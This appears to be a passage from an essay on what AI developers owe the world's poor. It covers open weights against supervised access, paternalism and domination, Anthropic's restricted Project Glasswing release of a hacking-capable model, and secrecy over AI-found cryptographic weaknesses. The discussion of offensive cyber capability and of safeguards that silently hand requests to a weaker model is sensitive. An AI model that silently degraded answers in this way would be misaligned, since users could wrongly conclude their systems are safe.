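Under the formula, the hospitals in the poor country would gain nothing from a model's weights, because without machines and technicians the file would add to *x* but not change *b*. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap between an open licence and real access. An alliance backed by governments and development banks certifies open software as a "digital public good" if it meets standards of openness and safety. In a foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that the alliance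 has not yet recognised any AI system under its standard.

London and Heidari also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. Being able to play music through a voice-controlled speaker instead of picking up a phone is a trivial benefit for most people. A benefit is meaningful if it helps someone reach or improve on a decent minimum in basic matters such as health and bodily safety, or if it improves the best lives open to them by their own standards. A scan reading that catches a tumour will usually do both. Free access to a chatbot may do neither, so having millions of free users doesn't show that a developer has helped them much.

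They add two conditions that any interaction must meet to be permissible, whether or not it is meant to help. It must not push every life open to a person below the minimum. And for each of the best lives she could have led before, it must leave her a life that is at least as good in every respect she cares about.

The second condition is strict because it doesn't let gains in one part of life make up for losses in another. For example, a rural doctor might care about both her patients and her time at home. One of her two best options scores 6 for patients and 4 for home, and the other scores 4 and 6. A new AI service then changes how the hospital works and leaves her only one option, which scores 9 and 3. Her total rises from 10 to 12, but she loses both of the options she valued most without being consulted.

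London and Heidari's condition is too strict as a test of whether sharing is permissible. Free readings might put the country's only private radiologist out of business, and she might never find work she liked as much. The condition would then seem to forbid the service, however many patients it saved. But like Nozick's shopkeeper, she has no complaint merely because a new competitor takes her customers. The condition works better as a reminder to ask who will lose something when a developer shares, and what they will lose.

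The model also doesn't establish that any particular company has to help. London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to the minimum, but they say little about who must provide it. They do offer a way to tell whether a company with such a duty has fulfilled it.

### When help becomes control

A developer can also wrong people while giving them something useful, for example by being paternalistic. London and Heidari think a helper is justified in overriding a competent adult's choice for her own good only if the helper knows what she would choose with full information, she is missing a fact that would change her mind, there is no way to tell her, and the intervention does her less harm than it prevents. Their example is pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train.

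Suppose the firm hides its model's uncertainty from local doctors because it expects them to misunderstand the numbers. That fails the test, because the firm could explain the numbers. Refusing to give the hospitals the weights is different, because the firm is protecting other people from somebody who might use the model to make a pathogen. It isn't claiming to know what is good for the hospitals.

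Exploitation is harder to identify. The firm might read scans for free in return for the right to train its next product on them. The health ministry could agree with full information, and its patients would be better off. London and Heidari follow philosophers who think such a deal can still be wrong if its terms are unfair. Those philosophers disagree about what fairness requires. Some think fair terms are those an ideal market would produce, while others think the worse-off side should get the larger share. A deal that created $10 million of value and let the firm keep $9 million would fail the second standard but might pass the first.

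This complaint is puzzling if the firm may ignore the hospitals altogether, because it is then unclear how the firm could wrong them by offering a deal that both sides prefer to nothing. The puzzle largely disappears if the firm already has a duty to help, since an unfair deal then gives the patients less than they were owed. Someone who denies the duty has to find another explanation of what is wrong with the deal, or accept that it isn't wrong.

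Domination is a danger even when the terms are generous. Over ten years, the ministry might stop training radiologists because the free service is so good. The firm could then get almost anything it wanted by hinting that it might withdraw the service. London and Heidari point out that relying on a system for something vital makes people vulnerable to its failures. It also makes them vulnerable to its owner's decisions. A firm that cared about this would promise several years' notice before withdrawing, let the hospitals keep their own data in a form that other systems can read, and go on paying to train some doctors.

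### Weights, services and money

No way of providing access does well on every criterion. The table compares four options for a public hospital that wants a model.

| Form | What the hospital gets | What the developer gives up | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A permanent copy it can adapt, if it has machines and skilled staff | Almost nothing per copy, but perhaps many sales | Nobody can recall a copy or restore its safeguards |
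| Supervised access at the normal price | Use of the model without its own machines, if it can pay | Very little, since customers cover the cost | Misuse that the developer fails to notice |
| Subsidised service | The same use at a price it can afford | Computing power for every request | Dependence on a service that the developer may end |
| Shared revenue | Freedom to buy whatever it needs most | The whole sum | Waste or theft, and no part in the technology |

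Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect advanced AI to require a mixture of approaches, including open release, free services, provision by states and coordinated action between countries. They are right that technology has some advantages over foreign aid, which often comes with conditions that suit the donor. But a free service from a single company can come with conditions too. It is also no use to the two billion people who, they note, still lack internet access.

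Even people whose only aim is the public good have reason to limit open release. In another foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, two officials of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring full openness of data and weights could encourage misuse and so defeat the purpose of calling something a public good. They treat openness as one way of serving the public, which seems right. Hospital patients, for example, need accurate readings, and it matters little to them who holds the model file.

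A firm may not have to choose between releasing a dangerous model and offering hospitals a service that it might later withdraw. Nobody needs a model that knows about pathogens to read a chest scan. The firm could train a smaller model that only reads scans and give it to the hospitals. This model would run on cheaper machines and be of little use to a terrorist, and the hospitals could keep it if the firm lost interest. Building it would take some money and staff time, and it might be less accurate. But a firm that refuses to release its general model because of the danger has a reason to look for a safer substitute before it concludes that it can't help.

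Some researchers would rather not depend on companies. Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals for an international laboratory with the sole right to develop the most powerful models. Its member states might share access as joint owners. But some of the proposals would reserve for the laboratory models that are less powerful than those companies already sell. Governments have not agreed to any such laboratory, so for now companies are making these choices themselves.

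### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

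Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them. This finding supports the decision to restrict access. An open release in April would probably have helped attackers more than defenders, because defenders mainly need to find flaws so that they can repair them, while attackers also need to exploit them. The finding also suggests that the restriction could only delay wider access to these capabilities, since other developers would reach the same level within the year if the trend held.

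During those months, the strongest claims to the model belonged to people who never asked for it, such as a patient whose hospital would have to turn away ambulances after an attack. She needed working software but had no use for the model herself. The organisations that write and maintain that software had a claim to use the model on her behalf, because they could protect her with it. This claim is based on need and lasts only as long as the model is the best means of protection. A company that wanted Mythos to write advertisements had no such claim.

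Volunteers who maintain free software had a second ground for claiming access to models. Much commercial software contains code they have published for anyone to use, and AI developers also train models on public code. On the principle of fair play, a company that has used so much shared code has a reason to help maintain it. The volunteers' claim is stronger because they can rarely afford a leading model.

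Anthropic's release plans were another ground for the duty. The flaws existed before Mythos, so in April the company had a remedy for a danger it hadn't created. But if it planned to sell a similar model in June, it was about to add to that danger, and a firm that creates a risk owes protection to the people it exposes. In that case, Anthropic owed defenders a head start before the later release and couldn't fairly present it as pure generosity.

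Hospitals and water utilities had a weaker claim to the model than one might expect. The companies' open letter in August warned that such organisations would face a swarm of attacks, Axios reported. But most hospitals don't write their own software, and they can benefit from a repair without using the model that found the flaw. The exceptions are organisations with old equipment that nobody maintains any more. They may need money or engineers, and access to Mythos would not replace either.

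#### Was the selection fair?

It is fair to leave people out when letting everyone in would defeat the purpose, but the people who choose should have reasons that those left out could accept. Good reasons include how many people depend on a piece of software, whether its makers can act on what they find, and whether they can keep the model secure. The maintainers of a small code library used in thousands of products may deserve access before the developers of a famous company's app. Being a large customer of Anthropic is not a good reason, and neither is being based in the United States, unless location affects how safely an organisation can handle the model.

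Anthropic was badly placed to judge this alone, since it sells to many of the organisations it might select. But it had little time, and a committee that spent six months drafting criteria would have used up most of the head start. A private decision was therefore defensible for a few weeks in an emergency. It is much less defensible as a lasting arrangement, because a company that decides who can defend themselves has the kind of power London and Heidari call domination, even if it uses that power well. The later system, in which organisations apply for the less restricted version, is an improvement because outsiders can at least make their case. It would be better still if Anthropic explained its refusals and let someone independent review them.

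The duty also extended to people outside the programme, who should have received repairs as soon as these were ready and enough warning to install them. Once Fable was on sale, they could use most of what the model offered, but its safeguards could also restrict legitimate users. A hospital technician who asks about a weakness in her own network can look a lot like an attacker, so she may get the weaker model's answer. Anthropic should tell her when this happens, because otherwise she might think the best available model had found nothing wrong and conclude that her system was safe.

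OpenAI faced the same choice a few months later. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it announced in September that it would release its Astra model widely but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Now that two leading developers restrict access this way, their decisions about whom to trust affect people well beyond their own customers.

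### The dispute over cryptographic findings

In 2026 developers also had to decide what to do with dangerous discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. Such discoveries are harder to control than a model because a person can remember them.

Anthropic's researchers made some of their findings public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described weaknesses they had found with Mythos Preview, none of which affected any system in use. In November they had a result about a family of newer cryptographic methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic showed the result to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government before publishing it (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems.

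In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and that they would not publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

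VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration wanted a pause in this line of research as well as secrecy, and that it is unclear whether all the companies it asked to pause did so. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts part of this. She agrees that researchers should disclose such discoveries carefully, especially when others need time to repair their systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company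 that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't rely on it. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, made a similar point in July, quoted in Willison (2026). Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at testing new cryptographic methods, because much of the world is already changing to them.

The case for a pause depends largely on how likely others are to find the same weaknesses independently. If they will, a pause only delays defenders, but if they could get the results only by stealing them, a pause leaves them less to steal. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which supports Goldwasser's position. But those companies have enormous computing power, and VandeHei reports that breaking the encryption would take much more. A poorer laboratory might be years behind. On balance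 the case for continuing seems stronger, but that depends heavily on whether the companies can protect what they find.

The companies' position that details of the weaknesses should be withheld is easier to defend than secrecy about a safety test would be. People who rely on the weak methods need a warning and a replacement. The companies and the government have given the warning, and the replacement standards are already public. Publishing the details would do little more to protect most people and might help attackers a lot.

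Secrecy still harms people. American officials say that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so every month of delay exposes more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that the government's deadlines are 2030 and 2031 for its own most important systems and 2035 for the rest. The organisations that know most about the weaknesses therefore plan to move years before others have to. A small bank that can't see the evidence has to guess whether following them is worth the considerable expense.

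Outside experts could help with the decision if they could check the companies' assurances in confidence, as they did with the November result. In December the companies mentioned consulting only the government. That is awkward because the agency most closely involved, the NSA, breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. People in Brazil or Kenya rely on the same cryptography as Americans, and they have no reason to think the agency will put their safety first. A developer can't satisfy their claim by publishing the weaknesses, but it could let independent cryptographers from several countries examine them and give away the tools it builds to move its own systems to the new standards.
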